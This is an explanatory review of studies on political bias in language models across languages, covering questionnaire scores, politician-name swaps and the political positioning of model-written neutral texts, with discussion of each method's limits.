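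Thirteen of the 14 languages are Indo-European, so only Turkish allows a comparison between language families. But the study also allows comparisons within a branch. In Llama 70B, Aya 32B and Qwen 14B, Slovenian's social scores differed significantly from those of all four other Slavic languages in the study (Bulgarian, Czech, Polish and Russian), but not from those of Turkish.

Helwe and colleagues also found that Llama 70B scored furthest right economically in Turkish. Their results for English are different, however. GPT-4o was further left economically in nine other languages, including Portuguese, French, Arabic and Vietnamese, than in English.

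*Bias Beyond Borders* has the most convenient data for comparing language families, although it is mainly about a method for reducing bias by altering a model's internal activity. It gives one score for each of 32 languages, averaged over all 62 statements and combining the economic and social axes. According to the paper, negative scores indicate a left-wing or libertarian lean. The text attributes the scores to a DeepSeek model with about 7 billion parameters, so they describe a single small model.

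The table below groups the languages that have at least one relative in the data. Strictly speaking, Bantu is a branch of a larger African family.

| Family | Languages | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 15 | −0.65 | −2.49 (Portuguese) | 0.59 (Urdu) |
| Bantu | 5 | 1.60 | 0.34 (Swahili) | 2.62 (Zulu) |
| Turkic | 3 | −0.12 | −1.13 (Turkish) | 0.81 (Turkmen) |
| Austronesian | 2 | −0.70 | −0.93 (Malay) | −0.48 (Indonesian) |
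| Afro-Asiatic | 2 | −0.18 | −1.55 (Arabic) | 1.18 (Amharic) |

Portuguese and Spanish differ by 2.5 points, and other closely related languages also have very different scores. Persian (−2.17) and Pashto (0.58) differ by 2.8 points, and Arabic and Amharic by 2.7, again without overlapping confidence intervals. The language families' average scores, excluding Bantu, are within 0.6 points of each other, while scores within the Indo-European family span 3.1 points.

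Language family accounts for about half of the variance in scores among these 27 languages, but almost all of that comes from the high Bantu scores. Without the Bantu languages, it accounts for 6%. Randomly chosen groups of the same sizes would account for about 14% on average.

The Bantu result is the best evidence in these data for an effect of language family, but the amount of training text could explain it equally well. All five Bantu languages have little text online. So do Amharic and Pashto, which also have positive scores, unlike Arabic and Persian, related languages with more text. Differences in press freedom between countries are a poor explanation, since Afrikaans scores −1.04 while four other South African languages (Zulu, Xhosa, Tsonga and Northern Sotho) score between 1.2 and 2.6. The amount of text can't explain all the scores, however, because Portuguese and Spanish both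 have plenty of it.

The Western/non-Western divide does not fit the scores well either. The six Western European languages average −0.87 and the other 26 average 0.05, but Persian, Arabic, Polish and Turkish all score further left than English.

These scores may not measure a political lean. The researchers had a classifier rate each answer from strong disagreement (−10) to strong agreement (+10), scaled each rating by the classifier's confidence, and averaged the results. It is unclear from the paper whether they reversed the sign for statements where agreeing is the left-wing answer. If they did not, Zulu's high score would mean only that the model agreed with many statements in Zulu. The Turkic comparison is also questionable because the instruction printed for Turkmen is in Turkish and asks for answers in Turkish.

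The gaps between related languages also vary by model. In the GPT-4o scores that Helwe and colleagues published, Persian and Pashto are only 0.7 points apart, and Portuguese and Spanish, both well to the left, are 2.2 apart. Hindi and Urdu, whose speakers can understand each other in everyday conversation, are 6.9 points apart, compared with less than one point in *Bias Beyond Borders*. GPT-4o's Urdu score, (0.13, 3.59), is close to what a model would get by agreeing with nearly everything, so the gap may come from the test failing in Urdu.

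Country and language family vary less in the Pakistani study, because all five languages are Indo-European and their speakers share one national government. GPT-4o's economic score still ranged from −1.75 in Urdu to 2.38 in Balochi, which has far less text. This is consistent with the idea that the amount of text in a language affects the score, though the same doubts about the stability of the scores apply.

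### What the test can and cannot show

The Political Compass Test is a popular website that researchers have not validated as a survey instrument. Faulborn and colleagues raise this objection in *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) and find that the test exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. Some of the test's statements, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things," also have a doubtful connection to politics.

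The test's forced choices are another weakness. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended answers from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, the open-ended answers were further right and more libertarian. Helwe and colleagues add that models often refused to take a position or argued for several when not forced to choose. Helwe and colleagues still forced an answer because it makes comparisons between languages more reliable.

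Free answers have to be classified by a person or a program, which can introduce errors. In the Pakistani study, the classifier had low confidence in 38 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's Punjabi answers but none of its 62 English ones. A difference between languages can therefore come from the classifier instead of the model.

The wording of the instruction also affects the answers. The Pakistani study tried five versions and found that any two produced the same agree-or-disagree verdict on 68% to 95% of the statements.

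Later studies have partly answered this criticism by using many wordings. Gurgurov and colleagues used 11 versions of the instruction and found significant differences between languages in all seven models and on both axes, so chance variation from the wording is not enough to explain them.

These checks do not cover the translation of the statements. The 11 versions changed only the instruction and kept the same translation of each statement, so a misleading translation would have affected all 11 runs in the same way. The models' unanimous Thai answers would have looked reliable in such a check. The confidence intervals in *Bias Beyond Borders* show how much a score depends on which of the 62 statements the test includes, and they do not cover translation errors either.

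A tendency to agree or disagree is also hard to separate from a political lean. All seven models in Gurgurov and colleagues' study chose the two "disagree" answers slightly more often than the two "agree" answers, which pushes the social score on this test towards libertarian. One remedy would be to add a reversed version of every statement, as Ceron and colleagues did with European voting questionnaires.

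The test is more trustworthy for comparing two sizes of a model in English than for comparing one model's answers in English and Zulu. Both sizes receive the same statements in the language they handle best. Switching from English to Zulu means translating the statements, and it also changes how well the model handles the language and sometimes how accurate the classifier is.

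## Changing the politician's name in the same sentence

Name-swapping experiments test a model for political bias without asking for its opinion. Researchers show it a news sentence about a politician, ask whether the sentence is positive, neutral or negative about that person, then change only the name and ask again. Elbouanani and colleagues did this with seven models in six languages. The models rated politicians of the left and centre more positively than those of the right. The researchers concluded that the bias is stronger in larger models, and stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

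Other studies support the finding about left and right, but the other two conclusions have important exceptions. One small model separated the political groups in English almost as clearly as the large models did, and one large model separated them about as clearly in Russian and Arabic as in English.

### How the test works

In target-oriented sentiment classification, a model reads a sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" and labels the sentiment the sentence expresses towards X. An unbiased classifier should give the same label whoever X is, because only the name changes.

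The 450 sentences come from European news outlets and are split equally between positive, neutral and negative. The researchers rejected sentences that suited only one person, such as one about "IMF director Christine Lagarde". They also wrote a male and a female version of each sentence. Professional translators had produced the French and Spanish versions. For Russian, Arabic and Chinese, the researchers used the translation program DeepL and had native speakers correct the results.

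The researchers chose the politicians from Wikidata, a public database, and kept those who appeared most often in a large collection of news articles. Americans made up over 25% of this list, so they limited the number from each country and political group. That left 1,319 politicians in eight groups: far left, left, centre-left, centre, centre-right, right, far right and "big tent".

Each prompt contained nine labelled examples, followed by the sentence to classify. Combining 450 sentences with 1,319 names gives 593,550 prompts for each model in each language, and nearly 25 million in total.

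### The inconsistency score

The study's inconsistency score measures how much a model's labels vary between names, not between languages. It uses entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of answers is. If *p* is the share of names that receive a given label, the entropy of one sentence is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose a model labels a sentence negative for 80% of the names, neutral for 15% and positive for 5%. Then

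H = 0.80 × 0.322 + 0.15 × 2.737 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.88 bits

If every name received the same label, H would be 0. If each label went to a third of the names, H would be 1.58, the maximum. The inconsistency score is the average over all *m* sentences:

IC = (1/*m*) Σ H

The example uses base-2 logarithms. The paper does not state which base it uses, but changing the base would only multiply every score by the same constant.

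All 42 combinations of model and language had some inconsistency. The inconsistency score has to be read alongside accuracy, since a model that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect score of zero.

Entropy also doesn't measure the direction of the bias. A sentence with 80% positive and 5% negative labels has the same entropy as the one above, and the names labelled negative could be far-right politicians or a random selection. The researchers averaged the ratings within each political group to find the direction.

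### Left and centre above right and far right

For every model and every language, average ratings were higher for left, centre-left and centrist politicians than for right-wing and far-right ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, the lowest individual ratings were for Adolf Hitler (−0.81) and Heinrich Himmler (−0.55). Marine Le Pen scored −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. The highest were much closer to zero, at +0.14 for the Italian anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone and +0.13 for John F. Kennedy.

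A few notorious politicians do not explain the gap between the groups. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, so one extreme score has little influence. They published results for 41 of the 42 combinations of model and language. GPT-4o-mini's Chinese results are identical to its English ones, presumably by mistake, which leaves 40 usable sets. The left ranked significantly above the far right (p < 0.01) in 37 of them. The exceptions were Mistral 7B in Chinese and Arabic and Qwen 7B in Arabic.

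The left ranked above the far left in all 40 sets, and the difference was significant in 21, so the models did not simply prefer politicians who were further left. In English, Mistral 7B even rated the centre-right significantly higher than the far left.

In their study of parliamentary voting records, Chen and colleagues found a similar bias against the right when they swapped party names instead of politicians' names. They asked models to vote on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions, first without a party name and then with each party in turn as the sponsor. They scored each party by how much naming it changed the share of motions a model supported, so a drop from 60% to 50% gives a score of −10.

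Right-wing and far-right parties got the clearest negative scores, especially in Llama 3 8B and the two GPT models. But Mistral 7B penalised nearly all the Norwegian parties, and Llama 2 7B became more supportive of all the Spanish ones. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, so something other than size must explain the contrast between them.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elbouanani's team has since analysed 1.9 billion data points in a second name-swapping study. That study again found that models penalise right-wing politicians and favour left-wing ones.

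Yeste and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They took 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders, removed identifying names, and showed each post either unsigned or signed by one of the three. The model judged the posts while playing 791 fictional people with different values. Compared with leaving posts unsigned, adding the name of the centre-left leader Pedro Sánchez or the centre-right leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered support by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, while adding the name of the radical-right leader Santiago Abascal lowered it by 0.19.

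### Invented names

As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician's name with one that GPT-4 made up for a fictional person of the same gender, birth year and country. The differences between political groups largely disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly. Most of the political pattern therefore comes from what the models have learned about real politicians.

The differences that remained were small. Invented women's names averaged +0.03 and invented men's names −0.01. This gap slightly favours the left because about 90% of the far-right politicians were men. Models also rated Russian and other non-Western names lower. Of the ten invented names with the lowest published scores, three were Vladimirs and none scored below −0.06.

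CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary from the researchers' institute, reports that bias fell by about half. If that refers to the inconsistency score, about half of the original variation was unrelated to the politicians' politics. In that case, the score alone is a poor measure of political bias, because it also includes reactions to gender and nationality, as well as arbitrary changes in the answer.

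### Do larger models have stronger biases?

The study's evidence on model size comes from two versions each of Qwen (7B and 72B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B). The paper presents the strength of the bias mainly in charts, but its p-values allow a rough comparison. The eight political groups form 28 pairs, and the table counts those in which a model rated one group significantly higher than the other (p < 0.01).

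| Model | English | French | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen 72B | 20 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 16 | 17 | 7 | 9 | not published |
| Llama 3 70B | 22 | 22 | 22 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 18 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 20 | 20 | 12 | unreliable | 13 |

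These counts measure how clearly a model separates the groups, not how many points apart they are. Every cell uses the same politicians and sentences, so the cells are comparable.

The larger model has a higher count of significant differences in all 11 available comparisons, which supports the claim about size. The increase varies a lot, though. The count rises from 0 to 21 for Qwen in Arabic, but only from 9 to 10 for Llama in Chinese.

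Mistral 7B is the main counterexample. In English, French and Spanish, it separates the groups about as clearly as Aya, which is more than four times its size, and almost as clearly as Qwen 72B. In Chinese and Arabic, it shows no significant differences between the groups. A model evidently does not need 70 billion parameters to have a clear political bias in a language it handles well. The low counts in other languages may reflect weak language skills instead of neutrality.

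The two Qwen models may also differ in more than size. The paper's list of models gives both as 2023 releases, but its section on prompts calls the smaller one Qwen 2.5, a later version.

A newer experiment found the opposite relationship with model size, although it swapped countries instead of politicians. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models fictional incidents in which one country commits a crime against another, then exchanged the two countries. They asked the models for legal assessments and for arguments defending each side. An LLM judge scored how unevenly each model treated the two versions on a scale from 0 to 15.

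All seven models were less even-handed with pairs of countries in conflict or political tension than with fictional or uncontested pairs. Lower scores mean more even-handed treatment, and on the tense pairs the larger model scored lower in both the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score of all, 2.87, compared with 4.53 for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3.5-122B had the highest, 4.96, while the 397B version scored below 4.53.

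These scores also include variation unrelated to the countries. Abboud and colleagues found substantial differences between answers when they reworded only the opening sentence, and smaller models may simply give less stable answers. The judge also counted refusing the task for only one of the two countries as uneven treatment. The experiment therefore doesn't directly contradict the results for politicians, but it shows that larger models are not more biased on every political task.

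### Are larger models more consistent across languages?

Elbouanani and colleagues compared a model's answers across languages using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Suppose a model gives a politician the same label in French and Spanish for 360 of the 450 sentences. If each sentence with its label counts as one item, the two sets share 360 items and contain 540 distinct ones, so the index is 360/540, or 0.67. The researchers calculated an index for each politician and averaged the results.

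Qwen 72B's labels were more similar across languages than Qwen 7B's, and Aya's were the most similar of the three. The published comparison does not include the Llama models, so the evidence that larger models are more consistent comes only from the two Qwen models.

Greater similarity also doesn't necessarily mean a more consistent bias. Each sentence has the same correct label in every language, so a more accurate model's labels will match across languages more often. A classifier with no political bias that labeled 60% of the sentences correctly in each of two languages, and made random errors on the rest, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.28. With 75% correct, the index would be about 0.42. Larger models were generally more accurate in this study, so some of the greater similarity probably comes from accuracy.

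The counts in the table avoid this problem, at least partly, because they compare political groups instead of individual labels. Qwen's bias is more even across the six languages in the large model, where the counts range from 17 to 22, than in the small one, where they range from 0 to 18. Llama's is not. Leaving out Arabic, its counts range from 7 to 17 in the small model and from 10 to 22 in the large one.

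Recent models still vary widely in how consistently they answer across languages. In Barmettler's test on 48 Swiss referendums, Claude gave the same answer in all four languages on 94% of the votes, Qwen on 83%, and Llama on 58%.

### Western languages, or languages the models know well?

Elbouanani and colleagues report that the bias is stronger in the three Western languages than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Russian's average ratings are closer to those of Arabic and Chinese, even though it belongs to the same language family as the Western languages.

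For the five models with complete results, the average count is 19.5 in the Western languages, 14.4 in Russian, 10.2 in Arabic and 8.8 in Chinese. Russian is roughly halfway between the Western languages and the other two, so neither grouping fits neatly. You would also expect a gradual decline if the models handle Russian worse than French but better than Arabic.

Qwen 72B shows almost no divide between Western and other languages, with 20 significant differences in English, 20 in Russian and 21 in Arabic, so whatever weakens the bias outside the Western languages does not affect every model. Llama 3 70B shows the divide, with 22 significant differences in each Western language and 10 to 14 in the others.

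Elbouanani and colleagues describe Aya as the exception because it has clear biases in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. They suggest that this comes from its training, since Cohere translated much of the training data from English and similar languages, and the translations may have carried over political associations. Aya's counts are much higher than Mistral 7B's in Chinese and Arabic. But its counts in the three languages are close to Llama 3 70B's, and lower than both Qwen 72B's and its own counts in the Western languages. Aya therefore stands out less from the other large models than from the small ones.

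Multilingual training alone doesn't seem to be enough either, because the political positions Gurgurov and colleagues measured for the smaller Aya 8B were much more scattered across languages.

The design of the name-swapping study may exaggerate the difference between languages. The sentences come from European news and most of the politicians are familiar from Western media, so models have probably read more about them in Western languages. The French and Spanish translations were professional, but the Russian, Arabic and Chinese ones began as machine translations. The spelling of the names in Arabic, Chinese and Cyrillic script could also affect whether a model recognises them, and the paper does not explain how they were written.

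Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found a clearer Western/non-Western divide using a different method and the same six languages. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and judged what the writer probably thought of the person. The researchers tagged the figures with political positions, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation, and compared the average ratings for each tag.

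Ratings in English, French and Spanish were strongly correlated and relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism. Russian ratings were more favourable to supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union and to critics of the European Union, and Chinese ratings were more favourable to supporters of China's government. The main dimension of difference runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and explains 55% of the variance. The three Western languages fell on one side of it, and Russian, Arabic and Chinese fell on the other.

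Buyl and colleagues measured whom the models favour in each language, not how strongly they favour one side. Their results suggest that a model can look less biased in Russian on a European left–right scale because its preferences in Russian depend on political differences other than left and right. By contrast, models' answers to questions about China's government are more slanted in Chinese than in English.

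### Bias or a reasonable inference?

A name can help a reader interpret an ambiguous sentence, so a changed label is not always a mistake. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. They repeated an earlier experiment in which human readers judged whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration. They gave every statement to four models, two from OpenAI and two 70B Llama models, both without a party name and with each of four party names.

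One statement was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy," which could mean different things coming from the Greens and from the far-right FPÖ. Seeing either of those party names shifted the human readers' judgements, but seeing the names of the two centrist parties did not. The language models' judgements shifted for all four parties, and more strongly. Under comparable statistical models, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" judgement by 22 percentage points for people and 46 for the language models.

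The researchers argue that models learn these associations from the contexts where party names appear in the training text. If so, part of the shift is a sensible use of background knowledge, but the models relied on it more heavily than people did.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a model whose written explanation suggests a similar inference. The model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement had no author and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position. This makes the inference plausible, although a model's stated reasons don't necessarily show how it reached its answer.

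In Elbouanani and colleagues' experiment, the sentence is about the politician rather than written by them, so there is less reason to change the label when the name changes. But some sentences do not suit every name. One that passed the filter reads "At the time, he also recommended that Mussolini and Hitler develop closer ties," with Mussolini as the name to replace. Replacing him with a modern democrat produces a strange claim, which a model could reasonably read differently.

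The nine labelled examples in the prompt are a more serious concern, because one of them could teach a model to treat a far-right name as a reason for a negative label. It is the only example that names a far-right politician, Marine Le Pen, and its label is negative even though the sentence only describes candidates trying to win over voters who had supported her ideas. The researchers report similar patterns with numerical labels and with restricted answer options, but they do not report whether the political pattern remains without the examples.

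The role a model plays also affects how it reacts to a name. In the Spanish experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked each fictional character, in a separate conversation, to place themselves on a left–right scale. Left-wing characters penalised Sánchez's name least, and right-wing characters penalised Feijóo's least. Within each group, the order of the three leaders matched their order in Spanish opinion polls from 2022 to 2026. The match was better for polls taken before June 2024, when the model's training data ends, than for recent ones. The model seems to have learned how different groups of voters saw these politicians at that time and applied the view that fitted each role.

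## Writing tasks: where a model's neutral text falls in 16 languages

Questionnaires do not show how a language model's political lean affects the articles, reports and summaries that people often ask it to write. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore used writing tasks to measure where the neutral text of 11 models falls politically in 16 languages. The language of the request affected the result about five times as much as the choice of model. The effect of language varied by topic and did not follow language families or a Western/non-Western divide.

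### How the test locates a neutral text

The 11 models come from nine developers in the United States, France, China, Canada and South Korea. The 16 languages belong to nine families, and the 14 topics range from gender equality and immigration to public transport. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, the researchers requested ten texts arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten neutral ones, for a total of about 74,000 texts.

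The researchers built each request by combining a format, an aspect of the topic and a word for the stance. One English request reads "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." They replaced "supporting" with "opposing" to request the other side, and with "regarding" to request a neutral text. Five formats, five aspects and five words for each stance gave 125 possible requests for each side of a topic, and the researchers drew ten of them at random.

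Software then turned each text into an embedding, a list of between 768 and 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. From the ten texts for a position and the ten against it, a simple classifier learned which patterns in these numbers separate the two sides. For each neutral text, it estimated the probability *P* that the text belonged to the "for" side. The score is

s = 2*P* − 1

A neutral text with *P* = 0.65 scores +0.3, slightly towards the "for" side, and a text halfway between the sides scores 0. The researchers repeated this with three embedding programs, standardised the scores and averaged them. One unit on the final scale is roughly one standard deviation, so scores can go beyond 1. The neutral point is the average score of the ten neutral texts.

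Each combination of model, language and topic has its own classifier. The classifier for a model's Thai texts on immigration therefore compares the neutral ones only with the same model's Thai texts for and against immigration, without any outside definition of left and right. Swapping the labels "for" and "against" would reverse the sign of every difference but not change its size.

The drawback is that the neutral point is relative. If all of a model's Thai texts, including the neutral ones, were to the left of its English texts by the same amount, the neutral point would be the same in both languages. It can also move when the neutral texts stay the same, for example if the texts against a position become milder.

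This method needs neutral texts to show which side a model favours when nobody asks it to take one. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* covers far more texts, about 444,000 headlines that four models wrote in five languages, but every headline argues for or against something, so they show only how the models argue. On the death penalty, for instance, Claude and Gemini relied on moral arguments, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek tended to use policy arguments.

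*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examines which arguments eight models emphasise in open-ended answers, using three measures of emphasis. All eight fell in the libertarian-left quadrant on every measure, though the size of the lean varied by measure.

Tests of the neutral point gave mixed results. The average text for a position scored above the average text against it in 95% of the combinations, but the classifier was much less reliable on single texts. Three people rated texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. Their ratings correlated with the classifier's scores at only 0.31 to 0.37 for single texts and 0.51 to 0.77 for topic averages. The two English raters' ratings of single texts correlated with each other at 0.64. The researchers calculated each correlation within one language, so these checks support the ranking of topics better than they support the differences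 between languages.

### Wording, language and model

Amayuelas and colleagues divided the variance of the neutral texts' scores among its possible sources:

| Source of variance | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language combined with topic | 6.4% | 54% |
| Language alone | 1.0% | 8% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or combined with language or topic | 1.4% | 12% |
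| Differences among the ten texts of one combination | 88.0% | not included |

One percentage column shows shares of the variance that remains after averaging out the individual texts, and the other shows shares of all the variance. Language, either alone or combined with topic, accounts for 62% of the remaining variance. That remaining variance is only 12% of the total, so language accounts for just 7.4% of all the variance. If you compared one English text with one Thai text, the difference would mostly reflect the particular requests.

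Random choices during text generation do not explain the 88%. When five models wrote the neutral texts again at temperature 0, which largely removes this randomness, the share fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. The differences come from the ten requests, but the format, the aspect and the stance word together explain only 6% of these differences. Some of the rest is probably measurement error, because the classifier places single texts imprecisely. The 88% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

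Even so, in a test with only one or two wordings, a quirk of the request could easily look like a political lean. To avoid this, *IssueBench* (2025) combines 3,916 writing requests with 212 issues, both drawn from real conversations with language models. It frames each issue in three ways, for a total of almost 2.5 million prompts, and counts a model as biased only if it consistently takes the same stance.

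Wording seems to matter much less on questionnaires. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave political tests to 26 models. According to Barmettler, they found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance and the phrasing less than 2%.

Part of this contrast comes from the measures. A questionnaire picks up any overall difference in position between two models. The neutral point removes such a difference if it shifts a model's "for", "against" and neutral texts equally. The finding that language matters five times as much as the model therefore applies to the neutral point, not to political bias in general.

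### No language leans one way on every topic

The table shows part of the results, averaged over the 11 models. Each number is the difference from the average of all 16 languages on that topic. Positive numbers mean the neutral texts were closer to the texts for the position.

| Topic | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.71 | −0.96 | −0.31 |
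| Gender equality | +0.23 | +0.33 | +0.47 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.40 | −0.47 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | +0.47 | +0.25 | −0.32 | +0.43 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Nationalism | −0.46 | −0.15 | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare access | −0.70 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.13 | +0.22 | −0.21 |
| Public transport | −0.23 | +0.31 | −0.03 | +0.81 | +0.06 | +0.18 | −0.17 |

English texts have some of the highest scores on democracy and some of the lowest on immigration, healthcare and nationalism. The low scores on both immigration and nationalism don't fit a left–right pattern, since opponents of immigration are often nationalists. This is why most of the effect of language depends on the topic, and correcting every English text by the same amount would not remove it.

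Thai and Swahili come closest to leaning consistently in one direction. Both are below the average on 12 of the 14 topics, by about 0.2 units overall. But their text leans against whatever the request names, including gender equality, immigration and military strategy, so it would be wrong to call either language more conservative.

The widest gap between two languages is 1.67 units, between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. The models may write milder arguments against democracy in Japanese than in Arabic, which would bring the neutral Japanese texts closer to the "against" side even if those texts don't criticise democracy.

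Some of the topics also lack two recognisable political sides. The requests about public transport ask for texts supporting or opposing "urban mobility", and those about healthcare mention "medical services", which hardly anyone opposes. Yet Chinese and Portuguese differ by 1.2 units on public transport, in the same direction in all 11 models. The researchers had expected language to matter more on value-laden topics than on technical ones, but it explained a similar average share of the variance in both, 8.1% and 7.1% respectively. If the effect were mainly political, you would expect a clearer difference between the two kinds of topic.

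### The models share a pattern, and the same translations

The average results of ten models predicted those of the eleventh, with correlations that ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 depending on the model and averaged 0.61. The correlation fell to about zero when Amayuelas and colleagues shuffled the language labels.

The variance shares explain why the correlation is not higher. Averaging ten texts reduces the 88.0 points of variance within a combination to 8.8. One model's results then contain 7.43 points of shared language pattern, 1.33 points of pattern specific to the model and 8.80 points of noise. In the average of the ten other models, the last two shrink by another factor of ten, to 1.01 in total. The expected correlation is therefore

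r = 7.43 / √[(7.43 + 1.33 + 8.80) × (7.43 + 1.01)] = 0.61

Without the noise, it would be about 0.9, so the models' underlying patterns are very similar.

One possible reason is that the models learned from similar text in each language. Another is that they all received the same translated requests. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the parts of the requests from English into the other 15 languages, and the study used only this one translation. If the Chinese phrase for "urban mobility" has different connotations from the English, all 11 models could react to it in the same way.

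The researchers reduced this risk by translating only short phrases, 1,770 in total, and never the models' output. By contrast, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that also translated the answers into English before a model identified their stance. Two other translation systems translated the phrases back into English, and a model from a different developer gave 89% of them the top score for equivalence. Two sets of checks both flagged 124 phrases, 94 of which were stance words such as "supporting" or "challenging". Errors in stance words are the riskiest because these words determine what the models write for and against a position. Swahili had the most flagged phrases, 19, so its apparent lean is less certain.

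In another test, replacing the neutral stance word with a synonym, for example "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Translation wording could therefore account for the differences between languages only if a new translation moved the neutral point more than a synonym does. That is possible, because a new translation could change the wording of the topic, the aspect and the format as well as the stance word. Repeating the study with a second, independent translation would show whether it does.

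### Families, values and civilizations

Eight of the 16 languages are Indo-European, and each of the others is the only one from its family, so the only possible comparison by family is between pairs of Indo-European languages and all other pairs. Related languages were barely more alike than unrelated ones. The average correlation, calculated from the published scores for the 14 topics, is −0.02 between two Indo-European languages and −0.08 for the other pairs. You would expect slightly negative values by chance, because each score is a difference from the average language.

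Grouping the languages into Western and non-Western works little better. English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese have an average correlation of 0.05 with one another. English correlates at −0.26 with French and −0.21 with German, but at +0.32 with Arabic. With only 14 topics, none of these three correlations is distinguishable from zero, but they provide no evidence of a Western group centred on English.

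Amayuelas and colleagues tested two cultural explanations. First, they compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries, on the 11 topics for which they found suitable questions. No topic showed a significant correlation after they corrected for the number of tests. With only 16 languages, though, the test could have missed a moderate correlation.

Second, they grouped the languages by how similar their results were and compared the groups with political scientist Samuel Huntington's "civilizations", such as Western, Orthodox and Islamic. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The index was 0.02 for Huntington's own scheme, with a median of 0.03 over 330 versions of the analysis. Several of the most similar pairs of languages came from different civilizations, including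 Spanish and Russian (0.67) and Hindi and Swahili (0.50).

The researchers did not test whether press freedom explains the differences, but the results on democracy don't fit that explanation well. If censorship pushed the models' writing against democracy, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Arabic should have low scores. The first three are close to the average, and Arabic has the highest score. The lowest is Japanese, whose speakers live mostly in a democracy with a free press. But because the measure is relative, it could hide an effect of censorship that changed all three kinds of text equally.

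A similar difference in method may explain why Buyl and colleagues did find a Western group when they analysed descriptions of political figures. They rated the descriptions in every language on the same scale, from very negative to very positive, so they could detect a shift that affects everything a model writes in one language. The two results can both be correct, because models may favour different people in Western and non-Western languages without placing their neutral texts differently between their own two sides.

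Prompts in closely related languages can also produce different political texts. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, used equivalent prompts in Russian and Ukrainian, both East Slavic languages, to request analyses of the same Ukrainian civil society document. The analyses differed substantially in ideological orientation and conclusions. The comparison covers only one document, so it can't show how common such differences are.

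### Are the two sides equally well argued?

A model can also be biased in how well it argues each side when asked to. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test for this, using pairs of requests that differ only in political side. An LLM judge checks whether both responses are equally helpful, with similar depth and evidence. It also records refusals and how often a response includes opposing arguments. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics.

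Amayuelas and colleagues applied the procedure to 12,318 pairs of their "for" and "against" texts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and it graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The model had given more help to the "for" side in 13.4% of all pairs and to the "against" side in 1.2%. Gender equality, immigration and climate change were the least even topics in every model, with 60% to 75% of pairs graded even, compared with over 82% on each of the other topics.

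People on the left are more likely to support the "for" side of these three topics, so the result is consistent with a left-wing lean. But it may also be easier for models to argue for something than against it. Separating the two explanations would require requests with the positions reversed, such as texts for and against restrictions on immigration.

The 14.5% depends heavily on the judge. On a smaller set of pairs that several judges graded, Gemini rated 86% as even and GPT-5.4-mini 97%. They often disagreed when a model had answered a request for one-sided arguments with a balanced overview or had rebutted the arguments it was supposed to make. Unlike Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini tended to count this as help. The researchers examined 12 disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* describes a similar problem with GPT-5, which sometimes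 accepted a response that looked helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Cohere's Command A was also unsuitable as a judge, because it graded its own texts as even 12.9 percentage points more often than the other judges did.

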